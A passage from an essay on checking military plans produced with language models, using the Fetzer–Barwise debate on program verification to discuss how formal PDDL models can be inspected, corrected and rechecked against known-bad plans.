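### Proof about a model and proof about the world

Computer scientists argued about what a formal check can establish long before language models existed. The dispute concerned program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which act as causes in a physical machine. He argues that proof can settle what an algorithm does, but that we can learn what a physical machine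 will do only from experience, which never gives the same certainty. He concludes that program verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers in the field had carefully described the limits of their proofs and did not promise an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied in the same issue that his target was the position of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. He added that people can verify physical systems, but never conclusively. His critics held a similar view, and much of the remaining dispute was about who had promised too much.

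In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians, Barwise treats the problem as common to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model describes the world only as far as the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. Barwise calls the mistake of forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it represents the Fallacy of Identification. But he rejects Fetzer's pessimism. People can have good evidence that a model fits, mainly because its predictions keep coming true, and they can revise the model when its predictions fail.

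He also points out that mathematical models of computers tend to be good because people build computers and understand them well, while models of a computer's surroundings, including its users, are much harder to get right. Fetzer's concern about physical machines is therefore the smaller problem in plan checking, since the chance that a processor will wrongly compare 45 with 40 is negligible. The greater danger is that 40 is no longer the correct figure for the bridge. Smith had made a similar point in 1985, observing that logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models but none of how models relate to the world.

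Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argues briefly against the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, so if the specification is always true, the proof takes one step. This refutes the literal claim, but it also shows how little a proof can establish. If the convoy problem's goal were always true, VAL would still be a sound checker when it accepted a plan in which no convoy moved.

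The best reply to Fetzer, for military plans, is that a formal model can be inspected. If a language model writes a prose plan that assumes a bridge can bear 60 tonnes, the text may never state that assumption. In a PDDL file, the figure is on a particular line. An engineer can read it, and the staff can test it with a plan they know would fail, one that sends 45 tonnes over the real bridge. Once someone corrects the figure, software can recheck every plan that passed under the old one and list those that now fail. With prose plans, the staff would have to reread them all.

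This reply assumes that somebody inspects the model. Barwise recounts a similar doubt that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis raised about program verification in 1979. They argued that mathematicians can trust published proofs because other mathematicians read them, but proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anyone reads them. Formal models of military operations have the same drawback. SOCAP's model contained about 1,200 facts for a single scenario. Barwise answers that better-structured programs and automated proof checkers would help. For a formal model, the equivalents would be a tidy layout and a growing set of known-bad plans, which software can run in seconds after every change.

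Correcting a model also depends on finding out that it is wrong and surviving the mistake. Smith says this requires some way of sensing what happened, the capacity to assess it, the resources to rethink the model, and the luxury of recovering from small mistakes. Exercises provide that luxury, because a convoy that meets a low arch in training loses only an afternoon, and the staff can add the missing rule that evening. But an exercise can't easily reproduce a bridge weakened by shelling or an enemy who feeds false positions into the database, so the facts and rules for those situations will usually be the least tested when a headquarters first needs them.
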